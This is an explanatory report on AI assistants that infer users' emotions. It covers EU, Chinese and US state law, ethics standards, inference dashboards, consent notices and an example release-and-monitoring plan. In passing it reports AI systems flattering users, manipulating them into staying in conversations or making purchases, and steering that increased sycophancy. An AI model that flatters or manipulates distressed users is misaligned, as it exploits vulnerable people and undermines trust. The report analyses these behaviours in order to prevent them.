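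If the example assistant ever carries advertisements, its team could instead show them only in conversations about a short list of approved subjects, such as recipes and travel. The system would still have to recognise those subjects, but it wouldn't need to infer whether a user was sad. This would reduce revenue, and a few distressed users would still see advertisements. The team could also choose not to carry advertising. Zoltan found no advertisements in Claude, Perplexity or the Gemini app, though Google was reportedly hiring someone to add them to Gemini.

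### Employers and schools

An employer might give its staff a chatbot for drafting documents, then ask the supplier which teams seem stressed. Answering would mean using the employees' messages for a new purpose. The GDPR requires companies to collect data for specified purposes and bars later uses that are incompatible with them. Compatibility depends on the link between the two purposes, the relationship between the parties, the sensitivity of the data, the likely consequences and the safeguards.

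Stress monitoring is hard to justify in a tool for drafting documents. It has little to do with that purpose, the results may count as health data, and they could affect someone's promotion. Asking for consent doesn't solve the problem, because European regulators doubt that employees can freely refuse their employer. Reporting only averages doesn't solve it either if the team is small. In a team of four, colleagues who know that one member is getting divorced may attribute a high average to that person.

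The employer may have a good motive, such as reducing burnout, but an anonymous survey would serve that purpose better because staff would know what they were answering and why. Employees who suspect monitoring may also guard their words, as users may when they fear triggering an alert.

A school that provides a homework assistant has a stronger reason to look at inferred emotions, because it is responsible for children's safety. If a pupil writes about suicide while asking for help with an essay, an adult needs to know. That can justify a narrow alert to a trained member of staff, if the school tells pupils and parents about it in advance. It doesn't justify a weekly chart of each pupil's frustration, and especially not the use of that chart in a report or a disciplinary hearing. The school should write these limits into its contract with the supplier and have the supplier switch off every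 emotion label the alert doesn't need, because teachers are likely to use a chart if they have one.

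## Checking what the law forbids and what it requires

Some laws restrict AI systems that infer how people feel, because such inferences are intrusive and often wrong. Others require a company to act when a user is suicidal or dependent on a chatbot, which it can't do without inferring something about the user's state. The rules for an assistant depend on whether its users type or speak, whether they use it at home or at work, how old they are and where they live.

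### What the EU counts as emotion recognition

The EU's AI Act defines an emotion recognition system as one whose purpose is to identify or infer people's emotions or intentions from their biometric data. Biometric data come from technical processing of physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics, such as a face or a voice. The content of a typed message isn't biometric, so a classifier that labels the eviction message "despair" falls outside the definition.

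Typing can still produce biometric data, and the law firm Freshfields lists keystroke patterns as an example. An assistant that inferred stress from the rhythm of someone's typing would probably be an emotion recognition system, even if it ignored the words.

The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) gives examples involving voice. A call centre that infers customers' anger from pitch and volume is using emotion recognition, whether or not the system identifies them. A smartwatch that infers its wearer's mood from voice and heart rate also qualifies, even if only the wearer sees the result. A system that detects a raised voice does not qualify unless it also infers that the speaker is angry. The Act treats pain and fatigue as physical states rather than emotions.

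Voice assistants are harder to classify. Some give the model only a transcript of the user's speech, but a model that processes the audio directly may represent the speaker's tone in its activations, even though nobody asked for an emotion label. The definition depends on the system's purpose, so an implicit representation alone may not meet it. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* considers a similar case, a meeting transcription tool that also infers emotions, and finds it unclear whether the Act's workplace ban applies when emotion inference is only a secondary function.

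### The ban at work and in education

Since 2 February 2025, the Act has banned AI systems that infer people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. The Commission's guidelines interpret both settings broadly, to include recruitment and admissions. CMS's *EU Commission issues guidelines on prohibited AI practices part II* gives the example of a call centre that uses webcams and voice recognition to track its employees' anger. The ban doesn't protect the call centre's customers, but an employer that analyses their voices must avoid analysing its staff at the same time.

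The exceptions are narrow. As the Future of Privacy Forum explains, the guidelines limit therapeutic uses to certified medical devices, and general monitoring of stress or burnout doesn't count as a medical reason. The safety exception covers protecting life and health, not preventing theft or fraud. An employer therefore can't analyse voices in meetings to find out which teams are stressed.

The ban could also affect suicide prevention. The Future of Privacy Forum suggests that the ban might cover detecting suicidal intentions at work or school, but finds it unclear whether it covers intentions at all. Freshfields reports that the Commission thinks intentions are covered. A school that wanted to analyse pupils' voices for signs of suicidal intent would probably need the safety exception, and would have to show that the analysis was strictly necessary and proportionate.

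According to the Commission's guidelines, the ban doesn't cover inferring emotion from written text. But the ban's wording, quoted in Wolters Kluwer's *The Prohibition of AI Emotion Recognition Technologies in the Workplace*, refers only to systems that "infer emotions of a natural person" and doesn't mention biometric data. The Commission takes the restriction to biometric data from the Act's definition of emotion recognition, and a recital (an explanatory passage before the articles) supports its reading. Only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation, so a company that sells text-based emotion monitoring to employers is taking a legal risk, though probably a small one.

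### High-risk duties, notices and current dates

The Act classifies emotion recognition systems that it doesn't ban as high-risk. Their providers' duties include managing risks, keeping technical records and making human oversight possible. These duties would have applied from August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the digital omnibus, postponed them.

| Date | Rules that start to apply | Relevance to an assistant |
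|---|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on manipulation, exploiting vulnerability and inferring emotions at work or in education | The first two apply to text and voice; the Commission limits the third to biometric data |
| 2 August 2026 | Notices about chatbots and emotion recognition | Users must know that they are dealing with AI |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for high-risk uses such as emotion recognition | Mainly voice and video |
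| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products | May include chatbots that are medical devices |

A high-risk system already on the market in December 2027 will be exempt from the new duties until its design changes significantly. This gives companies a reason to launch early, but an assistant that changes its model every few months may soon lose the exemption.

The notice rules also differ between text and voice. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), an organisation that uses emotion recognition must tell people by the time they are first exposed to it, even if it analyses the recordings later. The organisation doesn't have to explain why it uses the system. A text assistant only has to make clear that it is an AI, unless that is obvious. The AI Act doesn't require it to disclose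 that it also labels the user's feelings, although the GDPR requires companies to explain how they use personal data.

The European Commission doesn't treat language-based companions as high-risk in general, but accepts that a companion could become high-risk if it infers emotion from voice or video calls. Someone who speaks to a companion could therefore get extra protection that someone typing the same conversation to it would not.

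The digital omnibus also changed who enforces these rules. The Commission's AI Office enforces them, with some exceptions, when the same company develops both the model and the system that uses it. If the example assistant runs on another company's model, a national authority will usually enforce them instead.

### Manipulation and vulnerability

Two other bans in the AI Act apply whether or not a system uses biometric data, so they cover text assistants. The first prohibits subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The second prohibits exploiting someone's vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. Both apply only if the practice materially distorts the person's behaviour and causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

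The requirement of significant harm excludes many of the tactics described earlier. Persuading the user facing eviction to buy one month of a $20 plan is unfair, but a court might not consider the harm significant. Steering the same user into a high-interest loan would be much easier to challenge. The Independent reports a similar example from the Commission, in which a service uses manipulative design to push users into substantial financial commitments.

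The second ban, on exploiting vulnerability, protects this user because poverty is an economic situation, but it doesn't list loneliness or grief. If a companion app pressures a wealthy widow into large payments, she might have to rely on the ban on manipulation, unless her age or a disability made her vulnerable. That ban could be hard to apply if the app's model learned the tactic from user ratings, because the company could argue that the technique wasn't "purposefully" manipulative. The ban on exploiting vulnerability doesn't contain that word, and it can cover a practice that has a harmful effect but no harmful objective.

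Neither ban requires a company to monitor users' emotions. A team can check for violations with the comparison test described earlier, using consenting volunteers or invented messages, so it doesn't need to label every real user's emotions.

### Is the exception for text arbitrary?

The European Commission's reasons for restricting emotion recognition also apply to text, so the exception for text looks arbitrary. The Commission notes that people express emotions differently across cultures and situations, and that these systems have limited reliability. Both problems affect text too. The classifier that Dorn and colleagues tested often labelled non-angry tweets written in African American Vernacular English as angry. The other reason for the workplace ban is the employer's power over staff, which is the same whether the employer analyses their calls or their emails. An employer could perhaps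 avoid the ban by transcribing calls and analysing only the words, and the transcripts would be easier to search than the recordings.

The best argument for the exception is that people have more control over what they write than over how they sound. They can delete an angry sentence before sending it, but they can't easily hide a tremor in their voice. A ban on all inference from text would also be very broad. Language models represent emotion as they process text, so if the ban covered those implicit representations, the legality of almost every workplace chatbot would be in doubt. Even a narrower ban on written emotion labels could stop an employer's assistant from flagging a suicidal message.

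These arguments justify letting an assistant respond to what people write, but they are a much weaker defence of a dashboard that shows managers which employees seem angry. A better rule would depend on who receives the inference. It would let the assistant use an inferred emotion in its reply and in a narrow safety alert, but restrict sharing the inference with anyone who has power over the user. This rule would be harder to enforce, because an inspector would have to trace where each inference goes instead of just checking whether the system analyses voices or faces.

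### China requires companies to respond to distress

China's Interim Measures for the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services took effect on 15 July 2026. They apply to services offered to the public that imitate human personality, thinking and communication to provide ongoing emotional interaction through text, audio or video. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) summarises the duties article by article.

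| Articles | What the provider must do | Does this require inference? |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | Avoid excessive flattery, inducing dependence and harmful emotional manipulation | Mainly for testing |
| 9–10 and 12–13 | Calm users in extreme emotional states and encourage them to seek help; in life-threatening situations, intervene and contact a guardian or emergency contact | Yes |
| 16 | Protect conversations, let users copy and delete them, and get consent before sharing them | No |
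| 18 | Remind users who show excessive dependence that they are talking to AI, and display usage reminders for every two consecutive hours | Yes for dependence, no for the time limit |
| 19–20 | Stop when a user asks to leave, without prolonging the conversation | No |

Article 16 also bars providers from training models on sensitive personal information in conversations without separate consent, unless another law provides otherwise. Articles 19 and 20 would rule out the "one more thing" tactic that kept people chatting in the farewell experiment.

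Latham & Watkins links the two-hour reminder to signs of dependence, whereas the draft that regulators published in December 2025 would have required it for every user after two hours. A provider can show everyone the reminder after two hours instead of judging who is dependent, since a timer is more reliable than that judgement.

The draft also explicitly required providers to assess users' emotions and dependence, and to have a human take over when someone said they intended to attempt suicide. Neither requirement appears in the summary of the final rules, but providers still have to recognise extreme emotions and life-threatening situations to know when to act. The final rules are stricter for minors. The draft allowed emotional companionship with a guardian's consent, but the final version bans virtual partners and family members for everyone under 18, and children under 14 need a guardian's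 consent for other covered services. The final rule on training is looser, requiring separate consent only for sensitive information in conversations rather than for conversations in general.

These duties make providers collect more data. Users have to give their age and an emergency contact before anything has gone wrong, and parents can see summaries of how their children use the service. False alarms would also make the example assistant contact other people unnecessarily, about 10,000 times a week with the simple detector described earlier, or about 500 with a second check.

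The Measures exclude customer service, question answering, work assistants and education, unless they involve ongoing emotional interaction. Economic Information Daily's *New Regulations on the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services Take Effect* (2026) nevertheless mentions customer service as an area where anthropomorphic services are used, so what a product does may matter more than its label. The example assistant began as a work tool, but remembering users' troubles and regularly talking with them late at night could bring it within the rules.

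Providers must submit a safety assessment before launch and again when they reach one million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users. Fines start at 10,000 yuan (about $1,500) and reach 200,000 yuan (about $30,000) when a violation harms someone's life or health. For a large company, an order to stop the service would be a much greater threat. The Measures don't mention foreign providers, and Latham & Watkins thinks the rules probably don't apply to services run from abroad.

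### New York limits emotional questions and memory

New York's S9051B, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed on 28 October 2026, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Despite its title, the New York State Senate's *Prohibition on Unsafe AI Companion Features for Minors* (2026) covers more than companion apps. It applies to any generative AI system with a natural-language interface and "ongoing, adaptive responses", which describes most general assistants. Companies may not give minors twelve kinds of feature, including these:

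- outputs suggesting that the chatbot is human, alive or feels emotions
- personal opinions and emotional appeals
- flattery or sycophancy
- unsolicited questions or comments about the user's emotions that go beyond a direct response
- use of health, well-being or personal information that the user gave more than 12 hours earlier or in any previous session
- encouragement of suicide, secrecy or isolation.

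The restrictions apply unless the operator has used an approved method to check the user's age and doesn't know the user to be a minor. A user's own statement counts if they claim to be under 18, but not if they claim to be an adult. The state's attorney general can seek up to $25,000 per violation and the destruction of algorithms trained on unlawfully obtained data.

The law restricts the use of old information, but not its storage. *New York Told Chatbots to Stop Pretending to Care* (Brinsa, 2026) repeats an example from the Future of Privacy Forum in which a child mentions a peanut allergy and asks the next day about a chocolate bar that contains peanuts. The chatbot may have to answer without using the information about the allergy.

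The same problem arises with suicide. Suppose a 16-year-old tells the assistant that they can't see the point of going on, then opens a new chat the next day for help with chemistry. The assistant can respond to the first message and offer a helpline. But if it asks in the second chat how they feel now, it is asking an unsolicited emotional question and using mental health information from a previous session. Read literally, the law forbids both, with no exemption for safety checks. It could also prevent a company from combining warning signs across chats, which OpenAI was working on in 2025. The attorney general could reduce this conflict by issuing rules on crisis checks.

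Since 5 November 2025, an earlier New York law has required operators of AI companions to maintain a protocol for detecting suicidal thoughts and referring users to crisis services. S9051B leaves that law in place. But the earlier law defines a companion partly by its memory of past conversations and its unsolicited emotional questions, both of which S9051B restricts for minors. A company could therefore argue that its version for minors is no longer a companion, so the company has no duty to detect suicidal users of that version. A court might well reject this argument because it would defeat the purpose of both laws.

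### California, Illinois and Utah

California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, requires operators of companion chatbots to have a protocol to keep them from producing content about suicide or self-harm. The protocol must include a referral to crisis services when a user expresses suicidal thoughts. If the operator knows that a user is a minor, it must by default show a reminder at least every three hours that tells the user to take a break and says the chatbot isn't human. People harmed by a violation can sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

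SB 243 covers chatbots that give human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs. It exempts those that companies use only for purposes such as customer service, business operations or productivity. A general assistant that people confide in would have trouble qualifying for this exemption.

From July 2027, operators must report each year how many crisis referrals they made and how they detect and respond to suicidal thoughts, which they must measure using evidence-based methods. The number of referrals alone will be a poor measure of safety. If all of the example assistant's users lived in California, the detector with a 1% false-alarm rate would produce about 590,000 referrals a year, but only about one in eight would be for someone in danger. A company that missed most suicidal users would report far fewer referrals and might look safer. Brinsa describes a newer California law,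 SB 1119, that adds risk assessments and independent audits, which could reveal this kind of failure.

An Illinois law that took effect in August 2025 bars licensed therapists from letting AI detect clients' emotions or mental states. The ban isn't limited to biometric data, so it also covers software that labels the emotions in a client's messages. Because the law restricts therapists, a general assistant could label the same messages outside therapy. The law protects clients from unreliable readings, but it also prevents therapists from using the readings even as a second opinion.

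Utah's HB 452, from 2025, bars providers of mental-health chatbots from using what someone types to decide which advertisements to show them or how to present those advertisements, except when promoting the chatbot itself. The rule applies whether or not the company infers how the user feels. It doesn't cover general assistants just because people discuss their feelings with them.

### Free speech and age checks

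New York's law has drawn the strongest objections. Tech:NYC, whose members include Google and Meta, argues that the law's vague wording raises First Amendment concerns and could make companies restrict homework help and coding tools. Brinsa discusses an example in which a chatbot praises a child for confiding in it, and it is unclear whether the law would treat this as support or as banned flattery. The law also doesn't require a repeated pattern, so a single unexpected sentence might violate it.

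The free-speech objection is particularly strong against the ban on personal opinions, because that ban restricts what the chatbot expresses. In 2011, the US Supreme Court struck down a California ban on selling violent video games to minors, holding that the games were protected speech. Supporters of the New York law treat the banned features as unsafe product design. In *Prohibition on Unsafe Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026), a fact sheet supporting the bill, Common Sense Media objects to features that simulate companionship through personification and emotional engagement. Courts haven't settled whether a chatbot's output is speech. In 2025, at an early stage of a case against Character.AI, a federal judge in Florida declined to hold that the chatbot's output was speech.

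Age checks create a different problem, because adults have to prove their age to get the full version. The Business Council of New York State's *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)* raised privacy and security concerns about an earlier version of the bill. It also opposed giving individuals a right to sue, which the final text doesn't do. The enacted law partly addresses the privacy concerns. Operators must delete the information they collect once they have tried to determine the user's age, unless another law requires them to keep it. They must also offer at least one method that doesn't need government identification or that keeps the user anonymous to them.

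In 2025, the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law requiring age checks on pornographic websites. The ruling gives New York's case limited support, because states could already keep such material from children but have no similar rule for flattery or opinions. Adults who refuse an age check will also lose useful features. For example, a depressed adult who wants to stay anonymous may get an assistant that can't ask how they have been feeling since yesterday.

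Supporters argue that the danger to children justifies these drawbacks. Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill* (2026) reports that Alex Bores, the bill's sponsor in the Assembly, said lawmakers must act to prevent deaths like Adam Raine's. Preventing such deaths is a strong reason to ban outputs that encourage suicide or secrecy, which are close to what Raine's parents allege, but a weaker reason to ban every personal opinion.

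### One assistant under four sets of rules

The table shows how these laws apply to the example assistant, assuming that it labels users' emotions, remembers past conversations and has become a regular source of emotional support for some users. The workplace rows cover employees of any age and assume that their employer provides the assistant only for work. The New York column describes the rules from 1 January 2027.

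| Use | EU | China | New York | California |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text, consumer, adult | Disclose that it is AI; no manipulation or exploitation | Respond to extreme distress and dependence; contact someone if life is at risk | Check age before offering restricted features; detect suicidal thoughts if it is a companion | Refer suicidal users to crisis services |
| Text, consumer, minor | The same, with a notice that children can understand | The same, plus a minor mode and no virtual partners or relatives | No restricted features; the duty to detect suicidal thoughts may also apply | The same, plus a reminder every three hours if the operator knows their age |
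| Voice, consumer, adult | As for text, plus a notice if it infers emotion from the voice; high-risk duties from December 2027 | As for text | As for text | As for text |
| Voice, consumer, minor | As for an adult's voice, with a notice that children can understand | As for a minor's text | As for a minor's text | As for a minor's text |
| Text, workplace | Outside the emotion ban, according to the Commission; the GDPR still applies | Exempt without ongoing emotional interaction | Exempt as an internal or productivity tool | Exempt if used only for business purposes |
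| Voice, workplace | Inferring employees' emotions from their voices is illegal, except for medical or safety reasons | Exempt without ongoing emotional interaction | Exempt as an internal or productivity tool | Exempt if used only for business purposes |

Of these four places, only the EU has rules here that change when the user speaks instead of typing. A team can't comply everywhere by applying the strictest rule in each column. In China, the assistant may have to notice that a 15-year-old has become increasingly dependent over several weeks, but in New York it can't use what a 15-year-old said about their well-being in a previous session. The assistant therefore needs different memory settings in the two places, and the team has to know each user's location and approximate age to choose the right ones.

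## Setting the conditions for release and monitoring

A company can obey every law described in the last section and still release a feature that irritates or harms people. Before release, its team has to decide what the feature is for, how many mistakes are acceptable and what would make them switch it off. Published ethical frameworks help the team define the feature's purpose and what it should not do, but the team mostly has to set the numerical limits itself.

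### What the frameworks ask for

The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional body that also writes technical standards, describes its standard 7014-2024 as guidance for developing, deploying and retiring systems that try to emulate aspects of human empathy (IEEE, 2024). A working group chaired by Ben Bland spent about five years on it. In Technology and Society's *Emulated Empathy and Ethics in Action* (2021), members of the group explain that they didn't want to prescribe one correct set of ethics, but feared that companies could use a vague standard for "ethical whitewashing". They decided to combine firm guidance with self-assessment tools for developers.

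That standard mainly concerns biometric systems, such as software that labels facial expressions, according to *Is Deception in Emulated Empathy Innately Bad?* (Bakir and McStay, 2024). A text assistant fits better under an extension, IEEE 7014.1-2026, which covers general-purpose AI marketed as companions, assistants and similar partners (IEEE, 2026). About 70 people worked on the extension, with Andrew McStay of Bangor University as chair. The group distinguishes weak empathy, which is detecting and responding to someone's emotional state, from strong empathy, which adds fellow feeling and a sense of responsibility. They worry most that users will believe a chatbot has strong empathy when it has only weak empathy.

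The extension contains 29 recommendations. *Intimate Functionality* (McStay, 2026) lists some of the practical ones: explaining weak empathy to new users, repeating the explanation in long sessions, marking simulated support in the interface, looking for early signs of dependence and guiding distressed users towards human help. Emotional AI Lab's *The first ethical standard for AI companions* adds that companies should design for well-being instead of time spent in the app.

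Hume AI, which sells software for analysing emotional expression, has its own guidelines, written by an 11-member ethics committee. The Hume Initiative's *An initiative to steer the future of AI* lists Ben Bland and Alan Cowen, then Hume AI's chief executive, among the committee's members. The Hume Initiative's *Guiding Principles* require that benefits substantially outweigh costs, that developers test the system on each group it affects, and that the people affected give informed consent. Developers also may not use emotional behaviour to optimise for someone else's goals, such as purchases or engagement.

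*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues, 2024), a report by Google DeepMind researchers and outside academics, offers more analysis than rules. In its account, an assistant is misaligned if it unduly favours the user, the developer or society at the expense of the others. The report proposes four values for relationships between people and assistants: benefit to the user, human flourishing, autonomy and care.

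AI developers also publish guidelines for how their models should behave. In October 2025, OpenAI added a section to its Model Spec that discourages its models from contributing to isolation or emotional reliance. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, accepts a person's reliance on Claude if the person would endorse it on reflection. It says Claude should give emotional support while showing that it cares about the person having other sources of support.

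### Where they disagree, and who checks

These frameworks disagree about who decides whether an assistant is good for someone. The Hume Initiative treats the people affected as the best judges, while Anthropic considers what users would want on reflection, since what they want now may be bad for them. The ratings of Claude conversations described earlier support Anthropic's view, because users often approved of potentially harmful replies until they noticed the harm. But a company that decides what its users would want on reflection can easily decide in its own favour, so it should still ask them, preferably some time after the conversation.

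The Hume Initiative's *Ethical Guidelines for Empathic AI* cover technology "explicitly designed to respond to cues of emotion", but *Soft Law for Unintentional Empathy* (2025) points out that empathy can also be incidental to how a system works. A general assistant that constantly responds to emotion could therefore fall outside the Hume Initiative's consent rule if nobody designed it to respond that way.

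Bakir and McStay accept that an AI partner may sometimes deceive users by signalling empathy it lacks, provided that it doesn't betray their trust or exploit them. Véliz's proposal to restrict chatbots' emotive language would allow less of this deception.

| Framework | Does it apply to the example assistant? | Who checks compliance? |
|---|---|---|
| IEEE 7014-2024 | Partly, because it mainly concerns biometric systems | Mainly the company that adopts it |
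| IEEE 7014.1-2026 | Yes | The company, unless a regulator or customer requires more |
| Hume Initiative | Yes, if the team designs a feature to respond to emotion | Hume AI, for its own commercial customers |
| Google DeepMind report | Yes, as advice | Nobody |
| OpenAI and Anthropic documents | Only if the assistant uses that company's model | The company that wrote the document |

McStay admits that a standard counts for little until regulators refer to it in codes of practice, procurement rules or compliance guidance. Hume AI has more direct power because its *Use case guidelines* require every commercial application that uses its software to comply with them. However, there is little public evidence that it enforces this requirement. A developer's blog post, *I'm hopeful but wary of "empathic" AI*, gives a second-hand account from 2024 in which a Hume AI product manager said the company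 vetted all use. eWeek's *Google Pulls Top Talent From AI Voice Firm Hume AI* (2026) reports that Cowen has since left for Google DeepMind. A team that wants outsiders to trust its promises will have to publish its test results or pay for an independent audit.

### Showing users what the model infers

Most users can't see what a chatbot has inferred about them. *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (Chen et al., 2024) describes a system that displayed some of these inferences and let users change them.

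The researchers had language models write conversations in which the user had a particular age, gender, level of education or socioeconomic status. They ran these conversations through a Llama 2 chat model with 13 billion parameters and trained probes to identify each trait from the model's activations. To read a trait such as age, the software added the words "I think the age of this user is" and applied the probe to the last token. Their dashboard showed the probes' estimates beside the chat and updated them as the conversation continued.

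A user could also fix a trait, such as by setting education to "college". The software then steered the model towards that category by changing its activations before it wrote the next reply. Chen and colleagues trained separate probes for steering, because the probes that were best at measuring traits were less effective at changing the model's behaviour. The displayed number and the control beside it therefore used slightly different directions in the model.

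Nineteen people tried the chatbot with and without the dashboard. They appreciated seeing the estimates, felt more in control and used the dashboard to expose biased behaviour. In one case, the chatbot shortened a ten-day holiday itinerary to eight days, without explanation, when the user's status was set to low. A user without the dashboard would probably not have noticed.

Accurate estimates made some participants trust the chatbot more, while stereotyped replies made others more wary. That is a good result if the aim is for people to trust the chatbot only when it deserves it. Some participants were also uneasy to learn that the chatbot had a model of them at all. The dashboard gave them a reason to think about privacy, although the model existed without it. The estimates were less accurate for women, so they would have had more errors to correct.

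The study was too small and short to show whether people would keep checking such a display for months. The estimates can also change for trivial reasons. Even "Hi, how are you?" might move the estimated age from "child" to "adolescent" or "adult", according to an account of the same project (Berkman Klein Center, 2025). Users who see these estimates might think the system knows more than it does.

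In *Neural Transparency* (2025), Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn showed people designing chatbots a diagram of the traits their instructions would produce, including empathy and sycophancy. The diagram increased trust but didn't change how people revised their designs. A dashboard can therefore increase trust in a product without improving it.

### When the displayed inference is an emotion

A dashboard for emotions would be harder to build than one for age or education. Users can immediately correct a wrong estimate of their age, but they may not know whether they are angry or frightened, and may accept the displayed estimate because it looks precise. The display could also change how users feel. For example, someone who has just mentioned an eviction notice may feel worse after seeing a bar labelled "desperate" rise to 82%.

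If the display used emotion vectors, the reading might not be about the user. Hume AI warns its customers not to treat its labels as direct inferences of how someone feels. An emotion dashboard should follow the same rule, with wording such as "this message may express despair" instead of "you feel despair".

Giving users a control for emotion is riskier still. If a user sets the display to "calm", the software might steer the model's activations toward calm. This kind of steering made Claude more sycophantic in the experiments described earlier, and it could make the assistant overlook danger. A visible label can also expose the user, for example if an abusive partner sees "afraid of partner" on the screen.

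The team could let users of the example assistant control how it responds, rather than which emotion it infers, with settings such as "Don't ask about my feelings", "Keep replies brief" and "Don't use past conversations". Users could also open a link under a reply to see what the assistant had assumed, such as "I thought you might want help with the notice before the CV", and correct it. The model's explanation might not match the computation that produced the reply, so the team shouldn't present it as a record of that computation. The user's correction is useful even if the explanation is incomplete.

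### Consent and an honest notice

Users cannot consent, in the usual sense, to emotion inference if the only way to refuse is to stop using the assistant. A switch labelled "emotion detection" would mislead them if it turned off only the written emotion labels and left the model's implicit representation of emotion in place. The team should ask for separate consent to anything it can actually turn off, such as remembering feelings or using messages for research, and tell users plainly what it cannot turn off.

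IEEE's Ben Bland argues in *How do you feel about machines that can read your emotions?* that makers must explain how and why a system selects emotional data, models people's states and acts on the results. A team can do this for a classifier it built. For an implicit representation, it can explain only in general terms, since nobody selected the data for that purpose. An honest notice for the example assistant might read:

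> This is an AI. It may respond to how you seem to be feeling, which it guesses from what you write. Its guesses are often wrong, and we can't turn them off completely. You can tell it not to ask about your feelings, and you can turn off memory. We don't use these guesses for prices or advertising. A separate automatic check, which you can't turn off, looks for signs that someone may be in danger. If it finds them, a trained member of staff may read the conversation.

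A marketing department editing the notice is most likely to cut the two admissions that users can't turn something off, which are also what a cautious user most needs to know. The company should show the notice before the first conversation and again when someone starts to discuss a personal problem at length. Repeating it every few minutes would probably lead people to ignore it.

### A release file for the example assistant

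Suppose the team wants to release one feature: when a message suggests a serious personal difficulty, the assistant briefly asks what help the user wants. The team should write down the release conditions before it sees the test results, so that it can't relax them to fit. All the numbers in this file are illustrative.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Purpose | To find out what help a user wants with a serious personal difficulty |
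| Permitted actions | Ask one short question per conversation, adjust the tone and offer relevant practical information |
| Prohibited uses | Prices, offers, advertising, notifications, reports to employers or schools, stored profiles, and any change to the facts in an answer |
| Required evidence | Users welcome at least 55% of 400 sampled questions; in a randomised trial, the share of users who say the reply suited them rises by at least 5 percentage points; adding a sad sentence to 1,000 factual questions causes at most 10 extra errors |
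| Group error limits | The rate of unneeded questions differs by less than 2 percentage points between groups, and the rate of missed difficulties by less than 15 |
| Owner | A product manager, identified by name, who can switch the feature off without anyone's approval, and a named deputy |
| Conditions for switching it off | Any prohibited use; users welcome fewer than half of the questions in a monthly sample; signs of dependence are at least 2 percentage points more common than among users without the feature; or the underlying model changes and has not passed the same tests |

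The 55% figure comes from the earlier rule for weighing a response's benefit against its harm. If a welcome question does as much good as an unwelcome one does harm, the threshold is 50%. A sample of 400 has a margin of error of about 5 points, so the team needs a result of 55% to be reasonably sure the true figure is above 50%. If an unwelcome question did twice as much harm, the threshold would be 67%.

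A rise of 5 percentage points in the randomised trial would mean that one more person in 20 got a reply that suited them, which seems enough to justify the extra complexity. The team needs about 1,600 people in each arm to have an 80% chance of detecting that rise from a baseline of 50%.

For the factual questions, a limit of zero extra errors would be too strict, because a model's answers vary between runs. Ten extra errors in 1,000 answers is a rise of one percentage point, well below the average rise of 7.4 points that Ibrahim and colleagues found in warm models. Someone should still read those ten answers, because one wrong dose or court deadline may be reason enough to delay the release.

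The group limits depend on how often the feature makes mistakes. If 3% of messages involve a serious difficulty, and the system finds two-thirds of them but wrongly flags 2% of all other messages, about half of its questions will be needed. At that error rate, a gap of 2 percentage points between groups would mean that one gets twice as many unneeded questions as the other. With 1,000 messages about ordinary matters from each group, the margin of error on the gap is about 1.2 points, so a group passes only if the measured gap is 0.8 points or less. At the price Sun and colleagues paid for first-person reports, this sample would cost £4,200 per group.

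A group with no real disadvantage would still fail this test about 10% of the time. If the team tests ten groups, at least one will probably fail by chance, so when a group fails narrowly, the team should collect more data from it rather than drop it from the test. The limit for missed difficulties is looser because messages about difficulties are rarer and harder to collect, and because a user whose difficulty the system misses still gets an ordinary reply.

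The limit for prohibited uses is zero. Misreading a message is an expected error, but sending an emotion label to an advertising system means someone has broken a rule or failed to enforce it. The owner needs the power to act alone because a company may release a model despite its expert testers' doubts, as OpenAI did with a GPT-4o update. The owner's pay also shouldn't depend on how much people use the assistant.

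Switching off emotion modelling must not switch off the check for suicidal users, because someone could die without it. The check therefore needs its own file, with different thresholds and a backup.

### What to measure after release

The team should keep the feature off for a random 5% of users, or 50,000 people, while leaving the crisis check on for everyone. Otherwise it can't tell whether a rise in loneliness comes from the feature or from the time of year. These users may miss out on something helpful, so the team should end the comparison once the benefit is clear.

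Users' corrections are the quickest sign that the system is misreading emotions. A reply such as "I'm not upset, just fix the spreadsheet" shows that the system wrongly detected distress. A fall in corrections is harder to interpret, because the system may have improved or users may have stopped correcting it. Complaints help find serious failures, but few people complain, and the farewell experiment suggests that effective manipulation can go unreported.

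The team can survey users about the signs of dependence described earlier. If 5% of users report them, surveys of 2,000 people with the feature and 2,000 without it can measure the difference to within about 1.4 percentage points, which is why the limit in the file is 2 points. People who depend heavily on the assistant may be more or less willing to answer, so the team should also compare the two groups' response rates.

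The most informative measure is what happens to users after the conversation. A week after a conversation about an eviction, the team could ask consenting users whether they had found out the deadline, spoken to an adviser or told anyone else about the problem. Waiting a week gives users time to discover whether the advice was bad.

*IEEE 7010* (2020) is an earlier recommended practice for assessing how AI affects well-being throughout a product's life. The Hume Initiative also wants developers to measure well-being, using people's reports of their emotions and life satisfaction along with proxies such as health, progress towards goals and emotional expression. Emotional expression is a risky measure for this assistant. If the team judges success by whether later messages sound happier, it is using the assistant's unreliable emotion readings to check the assistant, and it may reward replies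 that teach users to hide their distress.

Session length is a misleading measure because a good conversation can be short. A tenant who gets the number of a legal advice line and leaves after two minutes may have been served better than one who spends an hour being comforted. Long sessions can also be valuable, so the team shouldn't simply reward short ones. Thumbs-up ratings may help the team find broken replies, but they can reward flattery and can't show whether the feature does good.

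### Auditing without reading everything

The team can learn a lot without reading private conversations. It can count questions, corrections and refusals for each version of the model, and run the manipulation comparison test on invented messages every time the model changes. For anything that requires real conversations, it should start with volunteers who have agreed to let reviewers read theirs.

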